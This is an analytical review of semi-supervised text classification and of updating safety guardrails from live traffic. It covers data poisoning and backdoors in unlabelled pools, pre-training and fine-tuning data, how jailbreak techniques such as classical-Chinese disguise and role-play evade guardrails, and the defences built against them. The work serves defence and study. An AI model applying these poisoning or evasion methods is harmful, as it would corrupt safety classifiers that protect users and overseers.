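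The full method, AUM-ST, works in rounds:

1. Train a teacher on the labelled texts, have it assign pseudo-labels to the pool, and keep those with a confidence of at least 0.7.
2. Train a separate model on the labelled texts and some of the pseudo-labelled ones, and record the margins.
3. Discard texts with a low average margin.
4. Train a student on the labelled texts and on heavily altered versions of the remaining unlabelled ones.
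5. Use the student as the next teacher.

The program also balances the categories among the unlabelled texts.

Sosea and Caragea tested BERT on eight classification tasks. With 50 labelled film-review sentences per category, accuracy was 80.1% with training on labels alone, 82.4% with self-training using a confidence threshold, 91.3% with UDA and 92.9% with AUM-ST. Most of AUM-ST's improvement over the confidence threshold therefore didn't require its new filter, the margin test, which UDA lacks.

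One experiment estimated the filter's value by giving UDA the same text alterations as AUM-ST. On four tasks, each run with four different numbers of labels, AUM-ST was ahead in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.2 points on average. This doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because UDA also trains for consistent predictions and doesn't use rounds of teachers and students. Running AUM-ST with and without the filter would isolate it.

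The average margin takes more computation than a confidence score because it requires an additional model. Sosea and Caragea report that their method used 15% more computation in total than ordinary self-training with a threshold, but finished twice as fast as UDA, which needed more training steps.

Selection mattered when Sosea and Caragea added outside text to a full labelled training set. On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, training on the labelled data alone gave 53.2% accuracy. Adding randomly chosen pseudo-labelled texts lowered accuracy to 50.3%, while adding texts selected by AUM-ST raised it to 54.8%. They did not study pools that differ greatly from the labelled data and measured only performance on ordinary text.

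For robustness, the average margin has much the same drawback as a strict threshold. An unfamiliar evasion may have a low margin even if its pseudo-label is correct, because the model takes longer to learn it. A wrong pseudo-label can also have a high margin if many similar texts in the pool share it, as may happen when the filter misses a new kind of disguise.

### Large models as annotators

A large language model can label a pool without the weaknesses of a classifier trained on a few dozen examples. *Semi-supervised Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes SemiEvol, a method that trains a large model on its own answers. SemiEvol first fine-tunes the model on labelled examples. Four differently configured versions of the model then answer each unlabelled question, with the three most similar labelled examples in the prompt, and the fine-tuned model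 combines their answers into one. SemiEvol keeps the half of these combined answers that the model is most confident about and trains the original model again on them and the labelled examples.

One of the seven tests was to judge the sentiment of financial news. Llama 3.1 8B was 81.7% accurate before training, 96.2% after training on the labelled examples and 96.2% with SemiEvol. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 93.4%, 98.0% and 98.9%. The unlabelled texts added nothing for Llama and 0.9 points for GPT-4o-mini. There was little room for improvement, and labels weren't scarce, with one labelled example for every three unlabelled ones.

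Selection still mattered on the harder tests, which used exam-style questions. When Luo and colleagues skipped the confidence filter and trained Llama on all the answers, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.3 points on the three tests they tried. That removed the whole gain over labelled data on two of them and most of it on the third. The unlabelled questions all came from the same datasets as the labelled ones, so the method was not tested on irrelevant material.

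Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, use a large model to teach two small ones. Phi-3, a model with 14 billion parameters, labels every text in the pool from a short instruction without examples. The method discards none of these labels and gives each a weight instead. Two RoBERTa classifiers, each starting from a different half of the human-labelled texts, record the probability that they assign to Phi-3's label after every pass through the data. The weights come from the mean and the standard deviation of those probabilities:

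weight for the first classifier = mean − standard deviation (from the second classifier's record)

weight for the second classifier = mean + standard deviation (from the first classifier's record)

If Phi-3 labels a comment toxic and both classifiers give that label a probability of 90% in one training pass and 10% in the next, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The comment's weight is the mean minus the standard deviation (0.1) in training the first classifier and the mean plus the standard deviation (0.9) in training the second. When both classifiers consistently give Phi-3's label a high probability, the text has a high weight in training both. The weights differ to keep the two classifiers from learning the same mistakes. Each classifier then trains again on its half of the human-labelled data, and the finished system averages their predictions.

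These are the error rates with the smaller number of human labels tested on each dataset:

| Dataset | Human labels for training | Phi-3 alone | Two small classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 20 | 4.78% | 6.77% |
| AG News topics | 40 | 12.67% | 11.35% |
| Amazon product reviews | 250 | 39.32% | 37.15% |
| Yahoo question topics | 500 | 33.53% | 29.31% |
| Yelp reviews | 250 | 34.62% | 33.15% |

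The small classifiers did better than their teacher on every dataset except IMDB. On Yelp, the best standard method using a small classifier's own pseudo-labels had an error rate of 43.35%, so most of the improvement came from Phi-3's labels.

The weighting also made the choice of teacher less important. Without examples in the prompt, Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3.1 had average error rates of 25.0%, 27.8% and 30.7% over the five datasets. The small classifiers they taught had rates of 23.3%, 23.6% and 23.7%.

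### What large models leave to do

Selecting equal numbers of examples by a model's predicted labels doesn't ensure a balanced pool. The Yelp pool contained 50,000 reviews for each star rating, but Phi-3 gave its most common rating to 67,796 reviews and its least common to 32,420. A developer who selected equal numbers by predicted rating would have removed many correctly labelled reviews and kept wrongly labelled ones. In a separate test, Rahman and Caragea made the largest category ten times as common as the smallest, and the average error rate on the Amazon, Yahoo and Yelp data rose from 33.0% to 34.6%. That increase is small, but the imbalance was much milder than in the earlier example, where malicious messages were outnumbered 99 to 1.

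Irrelevant text also remains a problem. The instruction for news articles required Phi-3 to select one of four topics, so an advertisement would receive a news topic. The developer could add "none of these" as an option, but would then need to check how often the model used it correctly.

A large model may also mislabel disguised text that the small classifier should learn to recognise. The language models tested in *SinoGlyphBench* had trouble with such text. Rahman and Caragea did not test this, because they used only ordinary text.

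A developer who uses another company's large model to label users' messages needs permission to share the messages as well as to train on them. Running an open model such as Phi-3 locally avoids sharing them but requires suitable hardware.

Training also takes more computing time. Over 30 runs on five datasets, Rahman and Caragea's method used 294 hours on V100 graphics processors, compared with 222 for standard methods. These figures cover only training, so labelling the pool with Phi-3 would take additional time.

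### Labels for checking

All these methods need labelled texts that they don't train on. In the Yelp experiment, Rahman and Caragea trained with as few as 250 human labels, but the dataset also provided 25,000 labelled reviews for validation, 100 times as many. A developer with that many labels would do better to train on most of them.

A developer needs some labelled data for checking even to choose the annotating model. On AG News, adding examples to the prompt lowered Llama 3.1's error rate from 25.7% to 13.1% but raised Phi-3's from 12.7% to 18.1%. The developer could not have determined from the unlabelled pool which prompt to use with each model.

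The size of the checking set depends on the rarest category. If 1% of messages are malicious, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten. If a classifier catches 90% of malicious messages, an estimate of that rate based on ten messages has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes about 100 malicious messages, and therefore a sample of 10,000. At ten seconds per message, labelling that sample would take one person about 28 hours. Checking only the flagged messages would be much quicker, but it would not show how many malicious messages the classifier had missed.

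## Planted text in an unlabelled pool

Irrelevant texts usually get into a pool by accident, but anyone who can post where a developer collects text can also add some on purpose, a practice security researchers call data poisoning. If the developer trains on the pool without reading it, the attacker influences the classifier without changing any labels. Collecting raw comments may therefore teach a filter to recognise new disguises while also letting an attacker plant an error in it.

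### How a wrong label spreads

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) was the first study of this weakness in unlabelled data, and all its experiments used images. The attacker chooses one image and the wrong class they want the finished classifier to give it, such as "bird" for a particular frog, and adds unlabelled images to the pool.

The attack exploits how semi-supervised methods spread labels from a few labelled examples to many unlabelled ones. A model first learns the labelled images, then trains on its own confident predictions for similar unlabelled images, and then does the same for slightly less similar ones. Carlini's planted images formed a series of small steps from a correctly labelled image to the chosen one, so the model extended the label from each image to the next. A confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because each planted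 image can pass it once the model has learned the one before.

Planted images amounting to 0.1% of the pool were enough in two-thirds of attempts. On CIFAR-10, that is about 50 images. The table gives successful attempts on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a dataset with 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images. (UDA was not part of the STL-10 test.)

| Training method | 0.1% planted | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted |
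|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 13 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| UDA | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| FixMatch | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

More accurate methods were easier to attack. In a comparison of seven methods on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three newer methods. It rarely succeeded against the four older ones, which included virtual adversarial training and reached roughly 60% accuracy at best. When Carlini made the three newer methods less accurate, the attack worked less often against them too.

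That last experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because it used a smaller model and fewer training steps, and shorter training also leaves less time for a wrong label to spread. Extra labels raise accuracy too, but they made some methods safer. When the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks fell from five in eight to one in eight against MixMatch and from five to two against UDA, but stayed at seven against FixMatch. The danger may therefore depend less on accuracy than on how heavily a method relies on its own predictions.

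In these experiments the attacker knew at least one of the labelled images. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, planting 1% of the pool made the model give the chosen image the intended class in only half of attempts, but the model mislabelled the image every time. A comment filter has two categories, so any wrong label would be the one the attacker wanted.

Later image studies examined backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misclassify any input containing a certain trigger. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) reports that planting examples amounting to 0.2% of the training data installed a strong backdoor and evaded the best existing defences. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) develops a defence for this setting. Unlabelled data may also help against poisoning. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data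 Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) examines self-training as a remedy for backdoors in labelled images.

### Evidence from text

No one appears to have published a demonstration of such an attack on a text classifier trained by self-training or consistency training. The attack might be harder with text than with images, because one image can change gradually into another, whereas text can only change in discrete steps. But UDA and FixMatch train on the model's own predictions for text too, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence of safety.

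Text classifiers also start from public language models, which could make an attacker's work easier. Carlini's attack succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the attacker had a copy of the model that training started from. However, that model had already learned the task's classes, whereas a language model such as RoBERTa hasn't learned "toxic" and "harmless" before fine-tuning. The result applies more closely to a developer who retrains an existing filter on a new pool.

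The nearest case in text is machine translation. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021; not the team that built *Adversarial GLUE*) attacked systems that translate German into English. The systems learned from paired sentences and from unpaired English sentences for which another model wrote the German. Like pseudo-labels, the machine-written German contains mistakes, and the attackers planted English sentences to exploit them. The trained system then tended to add an insult when it translated a particular name, so that "Albert Einstein" became "dopey Albert Einstein".

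About 1,000 planted sentences among 5 million were enough for the attack to work, and the usual score for translation quality hardly changed (33.5, compared with 33.1 for a clean system). Clean text gave some protection against the simplest form of the attack, whose success rate fell from 68.8% with 200,000 unpaired sentences to 0.7% with 5 million. The form that exploited the translation model's mistakes still worked on the larger system.

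Planted text can also do harm without pseudo-labels. In *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), planted text changed the word embeddings learned from an unlabelled corpus, and several models built on those embeddings then made mistakes on ordinary inputs. Filtering aggressive enough to remove most of the corpus did not stop the attack.

### Labelled data, pre-training and pools

Most recent work on poisoned language models concerns labelled fine-tuning data or the web text used for pre-training. Its results don't transfer directly to unlabelled pools, because the model learns something different from planted text in each setting.

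| Where the text is planted | What the attacker supplies | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fine-tuning data | Texts, often with labels or responses | The attached label or response |
| Pre-training data | Texts on web pages | The words of the text itself |
| Pool for self-training or consistency training | Texts where the developer collects them | The model's own earlier or current prediction |

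A developer who uses the pool for continued pre-training faces the risk in the second row.

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a small, constant number of examples planted in labelled data can install a backdoor in a safety classifier, and that robustness tests may not reveal it. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) describes how an attacker can add texts to an unlabelled pool that compromise the classifier even after annotators label them correctly. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoning.

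In pre-training, the number of planted texts seems to matter more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In all of them, 250 planted documents installed a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents did not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on labelled examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack.

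If unlabelled pools behave the same way, enlarging one gives no protection. Carlini's results don't settle whether they do. Planting images equal to 0.1% of the pool worked about equally well on CIFAR-10 (about 50 images) and SVHN (about 600). That fits an attack that needs a constant share of the pool better than one that needs a constant number of images, but the two datasets differ in other ways, and fewer images might have been enough on SVHN.

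Planted text reaches a comment pool much more easily than a pre-training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a web page would get text into a pre-training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters:

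0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Few of these obstacles apply to a pool for a comment filter, because the pool consists entirely of comments and must include the crude or badly written ones.

Graf and colleagues also pre-trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, at the highest dose, this raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, 2.6 points remained. Fine-tuning on trusted labels might similarly weaken the effect of continued pre-training on an unlabelled pool that contains planted text, but backdoors may be more persistent than a general preference.

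### When clean examples strengthen the effect

A large amount of clean text does not reliably dilute what an attacker has planted. It weakened the simple attack on translation but made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it strengthened the effect of the planted text.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every prompt came from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model still answered Michael in English. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without that instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 planted examples alone for the same number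 of steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the change.

The effect also occurred in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The planted examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, wrongly labelled 7. After training on 500 of them and on correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched images of those four digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

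Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the planted data, the trigger (the name or the patch) always occurs together with the task, so the model can link the unwanted behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task. In their simplified regression model, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger occurs outside the task is

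L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

p is the number of planted examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples match the planted ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The paper's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, L is 3% for 5,000 planted examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. If the clean examples are unrelated, L stays at 3%.

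This weakens two natural precautions. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may see no effect, even though the batch would do harm in the full dataset. Selecting relevant text usually makes a pool more useful, but it can also supply the matching clean examples that strengthen a backdoor.

The evidence comes from two small language models and the digit classifier. Enough planted examples can also work without clean ones. Clarke and colleagues did not test an unlabelled pool, since every example had a response or a label. In self-training, the model itself would have to produce the wrong labels before clean text could strengthen the link between those labels and a trigger.

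### What each defence detects and costs

Source control limits who can contribute, without examining what the texts contain. In a pool of 100,000 comments, 0.1% is 100 comments, which one active user could write. A cap on comments per account makes this harder, and a record of each text's origin lets the developer remove an account's contributions later. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. But people who evade moderation may often use new accounts, so excluding those accounts from a comment filter's pool could remove some of the disguises the filter needs to learn.

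De-duplication detects planted texts only if they resemble one another. Carlini's planted images did, so grouping similar images and deleting the largest group removed them all. The method depends on the measure of similarity, and Carlini warns that small changes to the images could defeat it. Graf and colleagues estimated that removing duplicate documents did not affect the survival of planted comments. De-duplication takes little computing time, but the largest group in a comment pool might be a popular joke or many spellings of the same insult rather than planted text.

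Filters that look for suspicious content have done poorly on fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tested several anomaly detectors and a language model judge. Most configurations found none of the planted examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that filtering and paraphrasing did not reliably stop their attack, and that audits of the finished model gave mixed results.

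Monitoring the training was the most successful defence in Carlini's experiments. An ordinary image's prediction depends on many others, whereas planted images mainly influence one another. The program records every prediction after each pass through the data and compares pairs of images:

score = Σₖ (change for u in pass k − change for v in pass k + 1)²

A score near zero means that v's prediction follows u's. If u's probability of being a bird rises by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in successive passes and v's rises by the same amounts one pass later, the score is 0. If v's rises by 0.2, 0 and 0.1 instead, the score is 0.11. The program averages each image's scores with respect to its five closest matches and flags the images with the lowest averages. In one run, ordinary images averaged about 0.02 and every planted image averaged below 0.0002.

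This defence separated planted from clean images perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the defence also flagged about 0.1% of the clean images. The developer has to remove the flagged images and retrain, which took another 20 hours on a graphics processor for FixMatch on CIFAR-10. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates. Comment pools are full of near-duplicates, so the method could raise many more false alarms on text. Carlini also expects future attacks to defeat it.

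Held-out tests detect poisoning that damages the classifier as a whole. In an earlier attack that Carlini cites, altering 1% of a spam filter's training data reduced its accuracy to chance, which any test would reveal. A targeted attack changes the label the classifier gives one input, and one extra mistake on 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. A backdoor also goes unnoticed unless the test happens to contain the trigger. To check for poisoning, the test texts must be labelled and come from a trusted source.

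Developers can also rely less on the pool. Wang and colleagues gave the trusted sentence pairs more weight in training, which weakened the attack but lowered the translation score by more than 2 points. The smaller system still did better than one trained without unpaired text, which scored 18.9. On the larger system, the stronger attack still succeeded 43% of the time.

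## Guardrails updated from live traffic

A company that runs a guardrail, the classifier that screens messages to or from a deployed language model, receives new unlabelled text every day. It can train the guardrail directly on that text, or search the text for topics the guardrail handles badly and then make labelled training examples on those topics.

Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, has taken the second course since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its update system, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). The guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 that labels each conversation harmful or harmless. Two of the paper's eight authors work for Sangfor and a third did the work as an intern there, so this is largely a vendor's account of its own product. The researchers have released their test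 texts.

### Searching traffic for unfamiliar topics

SESG's search for new harmful topics has five steps:

1. Convert each conversation into a single embedding for the whole text.
2. Find the ten nearest training examples and average their distances from the conversation.
3. Keep the conversation if this average is above a threshold. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores that training examples get when the program compares each one with the rest.
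4. Group similar conversations into clusters, and send a cluster to Sangfor's security staff once it has at least 30 members.
5. The staff decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers discuss, or noise.

The score in step 2 is

novelty = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(x, x′))

where x is the conversation's embedding and the sum runs over the ten nearest examples x′. Suppose the threshold is 0.30. A request for help with stealing passwords might have an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to its ten neighbours. Its novelty is then 0.15, and the search ignores it. A question about how to place bets in a dice game might have an average similarity of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.40. If 29 similar questions also pass the threshold, the staff see the cluster. Once the guardrail has trained on the topic, such questions have close neighbours and stop looking new.

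The score measures how unfamiliar a conversation is, not how harmful it is. The threshold is set so that one per cent of the training examples exceed it, so a million conversations that resembled the training data would still produce about 10,000 candidates. Clustering removes the scattered candidates, but it also leaves a new threat undetected until 30 similar conversations have arrived.

People still discover most new threats. Ming and colleagues write that they learn of new harmful topics mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices the guardrail has let through requests for help with gambling. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques for SESG from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, recent papers and security forums. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection too unreliable for such varied techniques. They don't report how many threats the novelty score found first,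 so its contribution is unknown.

### From 30 examples to 4,000

For each confirmed threat, the staff write a description and supply at least 30 examples. Three large language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) then write about 4,000 labelled conversations, half of them harmful. The guardrail trains on these generated conversations, and the unlabelled traffic only helps show what the training data lacks.

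The language models work out a jailbreak technique's rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that Sangfor's staff collected and labelled. One technique disguises requests in classical Chinese, so its rules include replacing explicit terms with archaic vocabulary and allusions. A request for a way to make a banned substance keeps the label "harmful" after rewriting. The models also rewrite harmless requests by the same rules, which trains the guardrail not to treat classical Chinese as harmful in itself.

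For a new topic, the models imitate the examples and write harmless conversations on the same subject. On gambling, for instance, the user in a harmful conversation asks which betting system is more scientific, while the user in a harmless one asks how banks can detect illegal payments. If all the harmless examples were about other subjects, the guardrail could learn to block every mention of gambling.

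### Checking and selecting the generated examples

Generated examples can have wrong labels, so a language model checks each one against rules taken from the staff's description of the threat. Under the rules for gambling, a history of casinos is harmless and a betting guide disguised as academic analysis is harmful. For jailbreak techniques, the system also checks that the batch covers ten categories of harm and that 20–30% of the harmless examples are close to the boundary. It sends failures back for rewriting. Ming and colleagues give no error rate for the labels that pass.

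The final selection depends on how well the current guardrail handles each example. The guardrail classifies every example eight times, and an example counts as hard if any answer is wrong or the average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps all the hard examples, then adds half as many easy ones for the label that the guardrail handles better and a quarter as many for the other label.

The published totals for gambling imply about 1,520 hard examples labelled harmful and 560 labelled harmless. The system would then add 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740. Harmful examples, which the guardrail was missing, still make up most of the set, but a smaller share than they do of the hard examples alone.

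Ming and colleagues compared this selection with three alternatives on two threats, gambling and role-play jailbreaks. The table gives the number of new training examples and the resulting F1 score in per cent.

| Examples kept | Gambling | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 → 97.3 | 4,000 → 98.5 |
| Hard only | 2,080 → 90.1 | 1,674 → 89.4 |
| Hard, with the rates for easy examples reversed | 2,980 → 94.0 | 2,368 → 97.3 |
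| SESG's selection | 2,740 → 98.6 | 2,235 → 98.4 |

(The 89.4 is probably a misprint. It is identical to the detection rate in the same row, and the published error rates imply an F1 of about 93.6.)

Leaving out the easy examples clearly did harm. But training on SESG's selection was hardly more accurate than training on everything, with only nine fewer mistakes on 756 test texts for gambling. The main benefit of the selection is a smaller training set, with 32% and 44% fewer new examples. This reduction carries over to later rounds, because each round trains a fresh copy of the base model on everything kept so far.

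A new version of the guardrail goes into production if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If its F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data. In the remaining cases, the system trains the model further by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missed harm than for false alarms. Two of the six rounds in the paper needed this further training.

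### Results on six threats

The table shows F1 in per cent before the first round and after the sixth, alongside the best score among eight fixed guardrails that have 0.6 to 9 billion parameters.

| Threat | Before | After six rounds | Best fixed guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
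| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 |

The improvements are large, but the tests favour SESG. Ming and colleagues drew the texts largely from cases that Sangfor's guardrail had got wrong, so the starting scores are lower than they would be on typical traffic. The final scores are high partly because a version must score 95 to go into production, and they appear to have applied that rule to the same test texts.

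Other guardrails probably score low on territorial claims both because they are weak there and because they follow different rules. One example labelled harmful is a question about whether Chongqing's hot pot restaurants must now use Korean chilli paste, on the premise that the city belongs to South Korea. Many developers would not class that as harmful. Unlabelled text cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on the policy a company has to enforce.

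F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake changed. On role-play, the original guardrail already caught 97% of harmful requests, but it blocked 67% of harmless ones. The version trained for this threat blocked 1.7% of the harmless requests, so nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

Ming and colleagues also recreated three published jailbreak attacks. Those test sets contain only harmful texts, so detection rates can be calculated from the F1 scores. Detection rates rose from about 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% for role-play and from 56% to 86% for logical notation. The guardrail had therefore learned something more general than the wording of its training examples. But the paper tests only these fixed attacks, not an attacker who searches for weaknesses in the updated guardrail.

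The updates did little harm to ordinary screening. Scores rose on five of six public benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth, raising the average from 85.3 to 86.8. When Ming and colleagues repeated the six rounds with three other base models, the largest fall on any benchmark was 1.7 points. They do not report false alarms on live customer traffic.

### Hours per update

A round takes about 16 hours. Staff spend 2 of them confirming the threat and preparing the evidence. Generation then takes about 5 hours, checking and selection take 3, and training takes 6 on eight H100 processors. Reinforcement learning adds 8 hours, for a total of 24. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and its staff could handle three or four threats a month.

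From April to June 2026, 15 new threats needed an update, and SESG handled 14 of them without staff taking over. Staff had to take over for an attack that used languages with little available text, because the language models wrote poor training examples in those languages.

Ming and colleagues say the new process takes roughly a fifth of the time. That fits 16 hours against 90, but 24 hours is three-fifths of 40. The manual figure is also elapsed time, and they don't report how much of it was human work.

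The 2 hours do not include searching for new jailbreaks, preparing test texts, reviewing before release or building the labelled pool that supplies the original requests. At ten seconds each, labelling 100,000 requests would take one person about 280 hours. A company without such a pool would have to build one before it could update its guardrail this quickly.

Ming and colleagues deliberately require a human to confirm each round before it starts, partly because this makes the system harder to poison with planted traffic.

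Uber also uses traffic to find gaps, but it changes written rules instead of a model's weights. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads a list of permitted requests and decides whether each message fits it. After deployment, Uber first runs the guardrail on traffic without blocking anything, and adds legitimate requests that the list doesn't cover. On a largely synthetic benchmark, using a list that had been revised once raised accuracy from 85.7% to 95.9%. That revision was based on mistakes on the benchmark, so the result doesn't measure how much live traffic helps.

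### Updating on unusual prompts

SESG's staff decide what is harmful before any training begins. Yang, Fu and colleagues (*AdaptiveGuard*, 2025) tried to automate more of the updating by treating unusual prompts as likely attacks. Their guardrail is a version of GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had built a customer-service chatbot. (A different team tested larger models with the Geometry attack.)

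The program measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's internal representation to the average for safe training prompts and to the average for unsafe ones. This distance counts a deviation as larger if the representations normally vary little in that direction. In the best version, a prompt triggers an update if it is further from the nearer average than 99% of the training prompts are. The update changes only a small set of added weights.

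In tests by Yang and colleagues, the detector flagged about 95% of 1,050 prompts made with ten known jailbreak methods. When the guardrail trained on the flagged prompts one at a time, it reached its best detection rate on a new method after a median of two prompts. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85% after this training, compared with 80% when the researchers updated all the weights.

Every prompt used for these updates was a real jailbreak, so the label "unsafe" was always right, but in live traffic an unusual prompt may be harmless. The reported precision implies that the detector also flagged about 3.5% of familiar prompts. At that rate, most flags would be false if only one message in a hundred were an attack. The tests included no harmless text in the attackers' formats, so a guardrail that learned to block everything written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits,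 would have got a perfect score on that attack.

Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its detector flagged none of the false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, because their wording is ordinary, and its F1 scores on these two threats were 18.8 and 70.1. On the other four, it flagged 20–60% of the examples, but they still trained it on the full set of generated examples, and it scored between 86 and 94, compared with 96 to 98 for SESG. The labelled examples therefore seem to matter more than the updating method. Ming and colleagues did not report a similar test of their own novelty score, so it may miss some of these threats too.

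### Retraining on the guardrail's own labels

A more direct use of traffic is self-training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, ordered by date. A detector was first trained on human-labelled prompts from the first month. Each week after that, it labelled the new prompts and was retrained on all the data so far.

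The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks detected. The threshold allows false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts in the first row and 0.3% in the others.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 95.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5 | 95.6 | 99.8 |

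Adding unlabelled prompts to a month of human-labelled data reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, as much as adding the same prompts with true labels did. This is unusually good evidence for training on unlabelled text, because people had shared the attacks online and the comparison kept false alarms constant. With only a week of labels and monthly retraining, the benefit almost disappeared.

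Selecting difficult prompts did not help here either. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector on only the half of the data it was least certain about, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 99.8% when retrained on all the data and 98.0% without retraining.

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could label most new ones correctly. The dataset probably made this easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, each combined with many harmful requests, so the same template could appear week after week. Jailbreaks made up 17% of the prompts, a much larger share than most services would see. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector.

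The detector did badly on new kinds of attack. The programs AutoDAN and GCG produce text unlike the jailbreaks people had written. Of the attacks that got a harmful answer, the detector caught 10% of AutoDAN's and 14% of GCG's.

Piet and colleagues therefore designed a second method that classifies prompts by their effect instead of their wording. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The method then combines the surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the method labels the prompt a jailbreak.

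This method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG ones, but it missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than self-training did and had a false-alarm rate of 1%. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to alert analysts, who could then add confirmed examples to the training data. Sangfor uses its clusters in a similar way.

Even this study of automatic updating needed substantial curation. An earlier collection supplied 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks, but only about 900 were usable. The rest included role-play stories written for a single purpose and harmful requests without a jailbreak. In all, the team checked more than 2,800 prompts by hand, including 1,200 from the supposedly harmless set, 54 of which were jailbreaks.

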